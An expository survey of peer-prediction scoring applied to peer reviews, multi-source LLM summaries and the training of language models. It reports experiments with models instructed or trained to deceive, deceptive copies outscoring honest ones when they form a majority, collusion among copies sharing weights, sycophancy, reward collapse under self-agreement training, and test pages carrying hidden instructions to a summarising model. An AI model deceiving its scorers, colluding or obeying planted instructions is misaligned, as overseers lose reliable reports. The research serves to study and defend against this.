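All four drops are statistically significant, and adding the abstract made GPT-4's reviews easier to distinguish from human ones. But individual scores vary a great deal. The differences are roughly bell-shaped, so a human review would score higher than GPT-4's about 56% of the time without the abstract and 64% with it. A reviewer paid for one paper would hardly notice this incentive.

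The test assumes that human reviews are better than machine-written ones, which was a safer assumption for GPT-4 than for current models. *PRISM* (2026) found that automated reviewers now match or exceed people on some measures of review quality. But human reviews pointed out more critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, while the scores of the five automated systems hardly differed between the two groups. This comparison favours the human reviews, because they had influenced the decisions. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) grouped papers by one human reviewer's rating. In every group, wholly machine-written reviews gave higher scores than the other human reviewers did, and the machine scores barely rose with the first reviewer's rating. A rating that barely depends on the paper provides little information about what a careful peer will write, so a mechanism that pays for information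 should pay little for it.

### Measuring information instead of asking a judge

An alternative is to have someone grade the reviews. At ICML in 2026, the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, could grade each review from 0 to 6. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), the lowest grade was for reviews that were dismissive, would fit any paper or appeared to be fully machine-written. Grading with a language model costs far less than paying a person, but the model may overrate fluent writing.

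Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, compared such a judge with an estimate of mutual information. Their measure, GEM, scores a review $x$ against another review $y$ of the same paper by

$$\ln P(y \mid x) - \ln P(y),$$

the pointwise mutual information, with both probabilities taken from a language model. The second term removes the advantage of being compared with a short or predictable review. Averaged over many papers, the score estimates the mutual information between the two reviewers. The other review doesn't have to be correct. If one reviewer's text is a garbled version of another's, the data processing inequality gives it a lower or equal average score, apart from the model's error. As before, a model first rewrites both reviews in a standard style. A variant, GEM-S, also conditions on the abstract.

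The first test compared each method's scores with an instructor's grades (A, B or C) for about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. The rank correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o as judge, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.43 for GEM. Without the rewriting step, GEM's correlation fell to 0.30.

The judge did much worse when Xu and colleagues tried to fool it. They altered human reviews of 300 ICLR papers and measured the change in the average score, in standard deviations:

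| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delete every other sentence** | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| **Delete them and let GPT-4o fill the gaps** | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| **Substitute a review based only on the abstract** | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| **Have GPT-4o reword it** | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| **Have Llama 3.1 reword it** | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| **Add meaningless sentences** | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

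The judge gave a higher score to a review by a model that had only the abstract than to one by a person who had the whole paper. It also gave higher scores to reviews that had been reworded or padded, while neither version of GEM did. This weakness is common among automated judges. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) produced 4,044 reworded versions of 674 human reviews, all with the same content as the originals, and 23 of 29 automated measures of review quality gave the new versions significantly different scores.

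How reviewers rank under GEM depends on what the payer conditions on. Xu and colleagues used GEM to compare human reviewers with a range of language models on 2023 ICLR papers. Several large models beat the human average under GEM and under GEM-S conditioned on the abstract. When the synopsis also included the strengths and weaknesses the authors had stated, the human reviewers came first. Xu and colleagues suggest that models list everything the authors admit, while people leave out what readers can already see. A human reviewer could also raise her score by copying the paper's limitations section, unless the payer conditions on it.

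Paying reviewers by this formula would also allow a new kind of collusion. Suppose Ann and Bea agree to complain that a paper ignores some obscure dataset. If the model gives Bea's complaint a probability of one in a million without Ann's review and near certainty with it, Ann earns about $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$. Standardising the style doesn't help, because the complaint is part of the content. In the running example, raters couldn't profit by always saying "high" if the shop calculated the probabilities from the reports it was paying for. Here the probabilities come from a model and don't account for the agreement. Benchmarks avoid this problem because people wrote the reference reviews beforehand.

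These scoring methods still need reference reviews that contain human judgement. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o wrote all the reference reviews, GPT-4o might get the highest score. Emi estimates that about a fifth of reviews at ICLR 2026 were wholly machine-written, so these methods would score many reviews there against a machine-written one.

The estimate is another source of error. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested three classes of estimator on artificial data and images, and each class beat the others in some settings. Xu and colleagues found that models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters ranked the reviewing models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. This offers some reassurance for text, but the two models are related and could share an error.

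### When workers copy from the same model

For multiple-choice tasks, the payer can calculate probabilities without a language model, but she may need one to recognise copied answers. Zhang and colleagues condition on labels from the payer's own model, so workers earn only from agreement that those labels don't explain.

Zhang and colleagues measure the correlation left after conditioning by adding up the differences between how often each pair of labels occurs and how often it would occur by chance. (Without conditioning, this sum is 0.16 for the two raters in the running example.) For labels of hateful comments, the sum was 0.165 for two people and 0.029 for two copiers of GPT-4 when the payer also used GPT-4. For comparisons of chatbot answers, it was 0.225 for two people and 0.256 for two copiers. Conditioning on a single extra set of GPT-4's labels did not remove everything its repeated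 answers had in common.

A lone copier still scores lower than an honest worker on the chatbot comparisons, because her labels are less closely related to an honest worker's labels than two honest workers' labels are to each other. Two copiers scored against each other do better than two honest workers. Copying therefore starts to score higher than honest work before half of a worker's peers are copiers.

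An older statistical method, which estimates each worker's error rates from the pattern of everyone's answers, sometimes finds cheats better than conditioning does. On the chatbot comparisons, when the copiers used GPT-3.5, the older method ranked a genuine worker above a cheat 96% of the time, compared with 91% for conditioning. When they used GPT-4, the figures were 68% for the older method and 85% for conditioning. The payer often doesn't know which model the workers use, so Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score for each likely model and keeping the lowest, since a copier should do badly on at least one of them. The payer can save money by labelling only some of the items. Labelling half of them was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one of their settings.

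Zhang and colleagues also adapted the method to written reviews. GPT-4 turns each review into a list of 19 numbers, one for each topic, such as clarity or novelty. Praise counts as 1, criticism as −1 and silence as 0. The payer uses a language model to generate her own review, then removes from every list the component that points in the same direction as her review's list.

In a simple example, each review is a list of three numbers, for clarity, experiments and theory, where 1 means praise, -1 means criticism and 0 means no comment. The payer's machine-written review praises the clarity and criticises the experiments, so its list is $(1, -1, 0)$. Ann agrees with both points and also finds a flaw in the theory, so hers is $(1, -1, -1)$. Bea criticises the experiments and the theory, which gives $(0, -1, -1)$, and Cat copies the machine's review. Bea's and Cat's lists are equally similar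 to Ann's, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. The payer then removes each list's component in the direction of the machine's list. Bea's similarity to Ann is still 0.82, but Cat's list becomes all zeros.

In simulations with 500 ICLR papers from 2024, this adjustment separated human reviewers from cheats better than plain similarity. Simply penalising reviews that resembled the machine's was unreliable. The proofs for multiple-choice labels don't cover this version, because the 19 topics are not independent questions of the same kind.

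### Scoring the sources behind an answer

Search engines now use language models to combine several web pages into one answer, which gives the pages' authors a reason to write whatever gets them included. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, treat each page as a reporter and pay it with a place in the answer. They consider comparisons based on text probabilities too fragile for web pages that vary in style and may be hostile. Their method, *Truthful Text Summarization*, compares pages claim by claim:

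1. To score a page, a model summarises the other pages and splits the summary into single claims. The author therefore can't choose the claims on which the system tests her page.
2. A model records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
3. The page earns Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for agreement beyond chance with every other page, and the system averages the results.
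4. Pages below a threshold drop out, and the model writes the answer from the rest.

Let $\pi$ be the share of claims that are true. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share that page $i$ addresses, and $\eta_i$ the probability that it supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one. If two pages' errors are independent given the truth, the expected score of page $i$ against page $j$ is

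$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\alpha_i\,\alpha_j\,\eta_i\,\eta_j .$$

If half the claims are true and both pages address all of them with 90% accuracy, the average score is $0.5 \times 0.8^2 = 0.32$. A page that contradicts every claim has $\eta = 0$ and scores zero on average.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 2,399 questions from two collections. For each question, a model wrote seven pages. Four paraphrased the correct answer in full, one gave it briefly, one was deceptive, and one contained hidden instructions to the summarising model. The table shows how often the final answer was correct:

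| | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary summary** | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| **Keep only claims that most pages support** | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| **Truthful Text Summarization** | 72.3% | 77.1% |

Truthful Text Summarization cost about seven cents per question. Another test added four pages that contradicted every claim. Majority scoring ranked a page with hidden instructions above the honest pages, while Truthful Text Summarization gave the four added pages scores near zero and still ranked the honest pages highest.

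The threshold, which Jiang and colleagues set at 0.06, can exclude good pages. A specialist's page that is right 90% of the time but addresses only one claim in six scores 0.053. Extra claims that no other page mentions don't lower its score, but not addressing the other claims keeps it low. If 95% of the claims are true, a page that addresses all of them scores only 0.061.

The threshold also weakens the guarantee, which requires many claims. Take the page with an expected score of 0.32, and suppose its author considers reversing a quarter of its positions. To ensure that she gains no more than 5% of the value of inclusion by doing so, the formula of Jiang and colleagues requires about 2,600 claims, far more than a short answer contains. They also offer a rule under which a page's chance of inclusion rises in proportion to its score. This rule needs only three claims but sometimes includes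 bad pages.

The easiest way to game the system is to publish copies of the same article. Suppose four independent pages are each right 90% of the time, and someone publishes three copies of an article whose positions are unrelated to the truth. If each copy supports half the claims, two copies score 0.5 against each other and zero on average against the honest pages. Averaged over six peers, each copy gets 0.167 and each honest page 0.160, so all seven pass. Jiang and colleagues rely on the search system to remove near-duplicates first. Their main tests could not reveal this weakness, because the most similar pages were the four paraphrases of the correct answer.

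Removing duplicates doesn't help when many separately written pages repeat the same mistake. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if ten pages state one thing and a single page contradicts them, agreement alone gives no reason to prefer the single page. They suggest giving more weight to reputable sources, though the system has to establish their reputations from other evidence.

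## Language models as the reporters

Developers usually check whether a language model's answers are true by having people or another model grade them. A grader weaker than the model can often judge only whether an answer looks right. Training on its grades then rewards persuasive answers, whether or not they are true. With peer prediction, a weaker model only has to predict one model's answer from another's, and the developer can compare that prediction with the answer the model actually gave.

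### Source, target and expert

Qiu and colleagues built such a method and tested it on models with up to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. In each round, one of them is the *source*, whose answer receives a score, and another is the *target*. An *expert model*, which can be far smaller than either, estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, once with the source's answer in front of it and once without. The source scores

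$$\ln P(\text{target} \mid \text{source}) - \ln P(\text{target}),$$

the same pointwise mutual information that GEM uses to score a review. The rounds continue until every expert has scored every participant against the others.

The expert's prompt presents the source and target as two students, Alice and Bob. It shows three earlier questions with both students' answers, then a new question with Alice's answer. The software calculates the probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer. Neither this prompt nor a second one, which leaves Alice out, requires the expert to decide who is right.

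The first of two theorems assumes that all participants and experts share a prior over everyone's answers. A participant is honest if it gives the answer it privately arrived at, even if that answer is false. Under the shared prior, honesty is an equilibrium for the same reason as under the 2005 method, and no other equilibrium has a higher average score. In any other equilibrium, the experts know how the participants distort their answers, so the average score is the mutual information between the distorted answers. Distorting answers cannot increase this mutual information, by the data processing inequality.

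The second half of this argument holds only if the experts adapt to what participants do. If an expert kept predicting honest reports, participants would again earn a reward for always saying "high", as they do under fixed payments based on old reports. The three examples in the prompt give the expert some chance to adapt.

The second theorem allows different priors, provided that those of the participants and the experts are random draws from one population. It limits how strongly two answers can be related ($I_0$) and how far two priors can differ ($L_0$). Let $|\mathcal{A}|$ be the number of possible answers. If there are at least

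$$\frac{16\,(I_0 + L_0)}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I_0 + L_0}{\varepsilon} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

participants and as many experts, then with probability $1-\delta$ nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by being dishonest alone. Suppose a question has four possible answers and nobody ever gives any of them a probability below 1%. Both limits can then be as high as 4.6. Keeping the possible gain below 0.1 with 95% certainty would take about 7,500 participants and 7,500 experts. The experiments used a handful of each, with experts much weaker than the participants and so hardly drawn from the same population. The case for the method therefore rests on its results.

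### Weak experts against deceptive models

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and hid the correct answers from the scoring system. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To restore it, they had four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answer questions, one of them instructed to deceive, and used an expert model with 0.135 billion parameters to score the answers. Training the less accurate model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs restored most of the lost accuracy. Pairs ranked by a judge model helped less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

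Three of the four copies of the model were honest, so most of the answers in the pool came from honest copies. The scores could identify those answers, but the experiment did not test what happens without an honest majority. The pairs were also fixed in advance, so the model could not search for answers that exploit the expert. Training an ordinary Llama model in the same way hardly changed it.

Another experiment measured how well the scores distinguished honest from deceptive copies of the same model. In this test, judge models that graded each answer from 1 to 10 did worse than random guessing against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times as large as the expert, and it generally improved as the size gap widened. The pattern was similar for participants from different model families, and for a model that had become misleading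 through ordinary training on human feedback instead of being told to deceive.

Qiu and colleagues explain this with a courtroom analogy. A juror who can work out the facts alone learns little from an informant, so the informant's honesty has little effect on her prediction. A juror who can't work them out relies on the informant, so a lie harms her prediction more.

The trend has exceptions. When the participants were an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5 7B, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters and on 77% when it had 1.5 billion, but on only 44% when it had 3 billion. All these participants date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show whether such small experts could follow the answers of today's strongest models.

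### When the scores favour wrong answers

Detecting a model that has instructions to lie is easier than detecting an honest mistake. Qiu and colleagues also measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| **0.135 billion** | 0.10 | 0.04 |
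| **0.36 billion** | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| **0.5 billion** | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| **1 billion** | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| **3 billion** | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| **7 billion** | −0.16 | 0.24 |

They note that even a good continuous score tends to have a low correlation with a yes-or-no outcome. This may explain why 0.19 is small, but it cannot explain the negative values. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

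One possible reason is that a more capable expert already gives correct answers higher probabilities, so the formula leaves less reward for a source that agrees with them. If the expert gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, a source that agrees with the target can earn at most $\ln(1/0.95) \approx 0.05$. But if the source and target share an unusual mistake that the expert gave a probability of 0.01, and the source's answer raises that probability to 0.5, the source earns $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$.

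The results also depend on the subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and using the best one. This requires some ground truth for questions like those the developer wants to score.

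Peer prediction can also reward deception when at least half of the reporters are deceptive. With four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

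Even with three deceivers, this smaller expert generally gave a participant a higher score for honesty than the same participant would have received by switching to deception while the others kept their strategies, as an equilibrium requires. But a developer who ranks models compares the scores they actually received, and a model that lies alongside others can rank first even if honesty would have raised its score further. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only deception by one participant at a time.

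### Judges that score one another

The determinant mechanism needs no expert, because it calculates payments from counts of matching and differing reports. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to three judge models with about 7 billion parameters each. A fourth model, the generator, answers test questions, and each judge reports whether each answer is correct. For each batch of eight questions, the mechanism calculates each judge's payment by comparing its reports with those of the other two. Over ten rounds, an algorithm raises the probability of verdicts that earn higher payments, and the majority verdict then guides the generator. The method adjusts only the probabilities of the models' responses, without fine-tuning.

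The table shows accuracy on four collections of questions, from school science (ARC) to graduate-level science (GPQA):

| | Best single judge before | Majority of judges before | Majority of judges after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-Easy** | 90.4% | 84.2% | 91.8% |
| **ARC-Challenge** | 82.9% | 70.7% | 87.0% |
| **MMLU** | 62.7% | 50.8% | 70.7% |
| **GPQA** | 17.4% | 9.2% | 22.5% |

Much of the improvement came from two weak judges catching up with a strong one. On ARC-Challenge, the two weaker judges rose from 57% and 60% to 86%, while the strongest rose from 83% to 85%. The final majority scored 1 to 8 percentage points higher than the best single judge. The GPQA result is still below the 25% expected from guessing among its four options.

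Chen and colleagues prove that judges restricted to strategies close to the truthful one converge to a truthful equilibrium. Without this restriction the equilibrium wouldn't be unique, because judges that all swap "correct" and "incorrect" earn the same payments as truthful judges. The proof also assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the truth, which Chen and colleagues justify by noting that each model runs separately. But models that learned the same mistake can repeat it in separate runs. In this experiment, the generator and two of the three judges were versions of Qwen.

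In one of their examples, the generator was asked for a case of learned behaviour and answered that a mouse runs from a coyote. All three judges accepted this wrong answer at first, and two still did after ten rounds. On another question, all three judges began wrong and ended right. The payment can't explain that correction, because the payment for a unanimous verdict doesn't depend on whether the verdict is true.

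### Training on the group's answer

The determinant game leaves the models' weights alone. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use a peer-prediction score to change them. Three models answer a mathematics question in random order, and each sees the answers before its own. The last answer, $y_N$, serves as the group's answer. An earlier model that answered $y_i$ to question $x$ gets the score

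$$r_i = \ln P_i(y_N \mid x, y_i) - \ln P_i(y_N \mid x),$$

where $P_i$ is that model's own probability. The model therefore acts as the expert for its own answer. A high score leads to a small update and a low score to a large one, through the weight $1/(1+e^{r_i/3})$. The weight is 0.27 for a score of 3 and 0.73 for a score of −3.

Feng and colleagues intend the large updates to move a model towards the group's answer. But their algorithm, as written, trains every model except the last on *its own* answer, with more weight if that answer predicted the group's poorly. It therefore reinforces the least predictive answers most strongly, the reverse of what a peer-prediction payment does. The last model trains on the group's answer, and the order changes in each of the five rounds, so any model can be last.

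The method nevertheless improved accuracy. Three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters gained an average of 2.2 percentage points on competition problems, 3.0 on simultaneous equations and 4.3 on arithmetic word problems. The largest gain was from 51% to 59%. Feng and colleagues found similar improvements for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their method also beat ordinary training on majority answers. For example, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 21.4% on simultaneous equations before training, 20.2% after training on majority answers and 25.5% after training with the new method. A comparison run with equal weights would show how much the scores contribute.

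The models trained, without the answers, on the same questions later used to test them, so the gains may not carry over to new questions. The gains also levelled off within the five rounds. The accompanying theory doesn't predict this plateau. It assumes that the group's answer starts better than any single model's and keeps improving as long as the best model has some ability. Its equations don't allow for mistakes that the whole group shares, and they imply that every model that starts with some ability, or trains alongside one that does, eventually reaches perfect accuracy.

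### Coherence within one model

A developer can also look for agreement among the answers of a single model. In Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, there is no peer and no payment. The method, *internal coherence maximization*, searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. For questions $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it maximises

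$$\alpha \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - (\text{number of contradictions}).$$

The search begins with about eight random labels. It adds or changes one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the total rises. The developer then trains the model on the resulting labels.

The first term's weakness is that giving every example the same label makes all the labels easy to predict, just as raters who always say "high" are easy to predict. The second term prevents this with simple rules, for example that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. The developer supplies these rules, which add a little outside knowledge.

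Wen and colleagues' method performed as well on a mathematics test and a test of common misconceptions as training on correct labels did. It was 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with about 60% for human annotators. They also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using 5,000 comparisons labelled by the method. On average, the assistant did about as well as a version trained on human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

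*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this can work. It treats coherence as a preference for simple explanations and uses the pretrained model to measure simplicity. The most coherent labels are those that patterns in the model's training text explain most compactly. These labels are accurate to the extent that truth is the pattern that best fits the questions.

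Wen and colleagues constructed a case in which the method did no better than chance. They defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, a preference the model could not have guessed. Failure is more dangerous when the labels follow a pattern other than the intended one and the developer doesn't notice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on political statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Performance on mathematics problems also fell when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions.

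This is the problem of shared irrelevant signals within a single model. Political leaning acts like the coloured boxes because it is easy to detect and consistent across examples. Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets in which nearly all examples had the same correct label, and sets that mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method reliably performed well. Combining several methods, or adding easy questions with known answers, helped only partly.

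### From equilibrium to training

Equilibrium theorems describe reporters who know the payments and choose the report with the highest expected payment. A language model in training produces answers, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so what the model learns to report depends on how it behaves at the start of training.

Suppose several copies of a model rate products, and the training algorithm rewards each copy by scoring its report against another's with the 2005 payments from the running example. The copies always report "high" signals honestly but report a share $q$ of their "low" signals as "high". A copy that saw "low" then expects its peer to say "high" with probability $0.536 + 0.464q$. Saying "high" earns it a higher expected reward once this probability exceeds the break-even point of 0.63, which requires $q$ above about 20%. Training that starts below this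 level moves the copies towards honesty, and training that starts above it moves them towards always saying "high". Both end points are equilibria, so proving that honesty is an equilibrium isn't enough to predict which one the model will reach.

Copies of a model can coordinate without agreeing on a plan, as human raters would have to, because they share weights. A training step that makes one copy hide complaints makes all of them do it. The theorems compare honesty with a change by one reporter while the others stay the same, but a change to shared weights changes every copy. Multi-task payments remove the reward for constant reports, but they still reward a shared rule that turns product names into "high" or "low", and copies with the same weights would probably arrive at the same rule.

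*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) directly tests whether the equilibrium property matters in training. The goal was to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. A model is given a true-or-false question and the user's opinion, and it generates a group of responses, each containing an answer and a prediction of how the rest of the group will answer. The Bayesian truth serum scores each response within the group without using the correct answer, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

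The original model changed its answer 23% of the time under pressure from the user, compared with 4% after training. Training also raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. The method worked about as well as using the correct answers as the reward, but it needed considerably more computation than other ways of reducing sycophancy.

Mytsyk and colleagues model each response as a reporter that has a private signal and maximises its score. All responses come from the same weights and prompt, so a common prior is easier to justify than it is for people. They prove that in a very large group a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one, and that the group can't raise its information score by agreeing on a single answering rule. But the signal is a sample of what the model believes, which they explicitly say need not be correct.

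They then replaced the truth serum with three other peer-prediction mechanisms. Honesty is in theory an equilibrium under all four, but only two reduced sycophancy: the original serum and the peer truth serum, which gives a larger reward for matching a rarer answer. The robust truth serum and a randomised version of it did not. Honesty is one of the highest-reward equilibria under the randomised version, but not under the peer truth serum. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore suspect that the extra reward for rare answers, rather than the equilibrium property, reduces sycophancy. They call this a conjecture because they tested only four mechanisms on one dataset.

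The training method, *group relative policy optimization*, is another reason for doubt. It compares each response only with others in the same group. If every response gives the same false answer, they all get the same information score, so the comparison doesn't favour a different answer. An honest group would have scored higher, but the method doesn't compare one group with another.

Longer training on agreement can also undo early gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for matching the majority of its own answers. At first, both its reasoning and the majority answers improved. With prolonged training, the model learned to maximise agreement itself, and its performance suddenly collapsed. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call this danger a "self-consistent illusion" in *Co-rewarding*. The peer-prediction experiments above were short or used pairs prepared in advance,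 so they provide little evidence about how the scores hold up under long optimisation.

Developers can also use peer prediction earlier in training, when they collect the human preferences that a model learns from. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Yu (2026) has people rank several items and pays each person according to how many pairs they put in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. For a broad class of ranking models, ranking honestly gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given payment as other strategies. Yu tested the mechanism on simulated rankings and on people's preferences for types of sushi.

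### Mistakes that models share

Peer prediction can reward honest models for false answers if they believe the same falsehoods. Suppose two models answer true-or-false questions, half of them true. On 80% of the questions, each model is right 90% of the time. The rest involve a popular misconception, which each model repeats 90% of the time. Within each type of question, their errors are independent. The two models agree on 82% of questions, so under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment each earns $0.82 - 0.5 = 0.32$.

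Now one of them learns to answer the misconception questions correctly 90% of the time too. Its overall accuracy rises from 74% to 90%. But it agrees with its peer on only 18% of those questions, and on 69% overall, so its payment falls to 0.19. If the payment guides its training, that training would favor a return to the misconceptions.

A written answer might avoid this penalty. Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. Unlike a bare "true" or "false", a written answer can explain the misconception, which could help an expert predict the peer's mistake.

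Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes were more similar among more accurate models, in a study of 130 models that compared only models from different developers.

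Similarity between language models makes a second model's opinion less valuable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with about 32% for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

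Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but on many of the hardest ones the majority outvoted the models that were right.

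Shared errors also distort grading by a judge model. Kim and colleagues found that when a judge's own answers are used as the truth, it overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts the wrong answers it shares with them. It underrates more accurate models because it marks their correct answers wrong where its own are mistaken. Peer prediction was meant to remove this dependence on the judge's knowledge, but when the peers share the judge's mistakes, peer prediction penalises the better model for the same reason.
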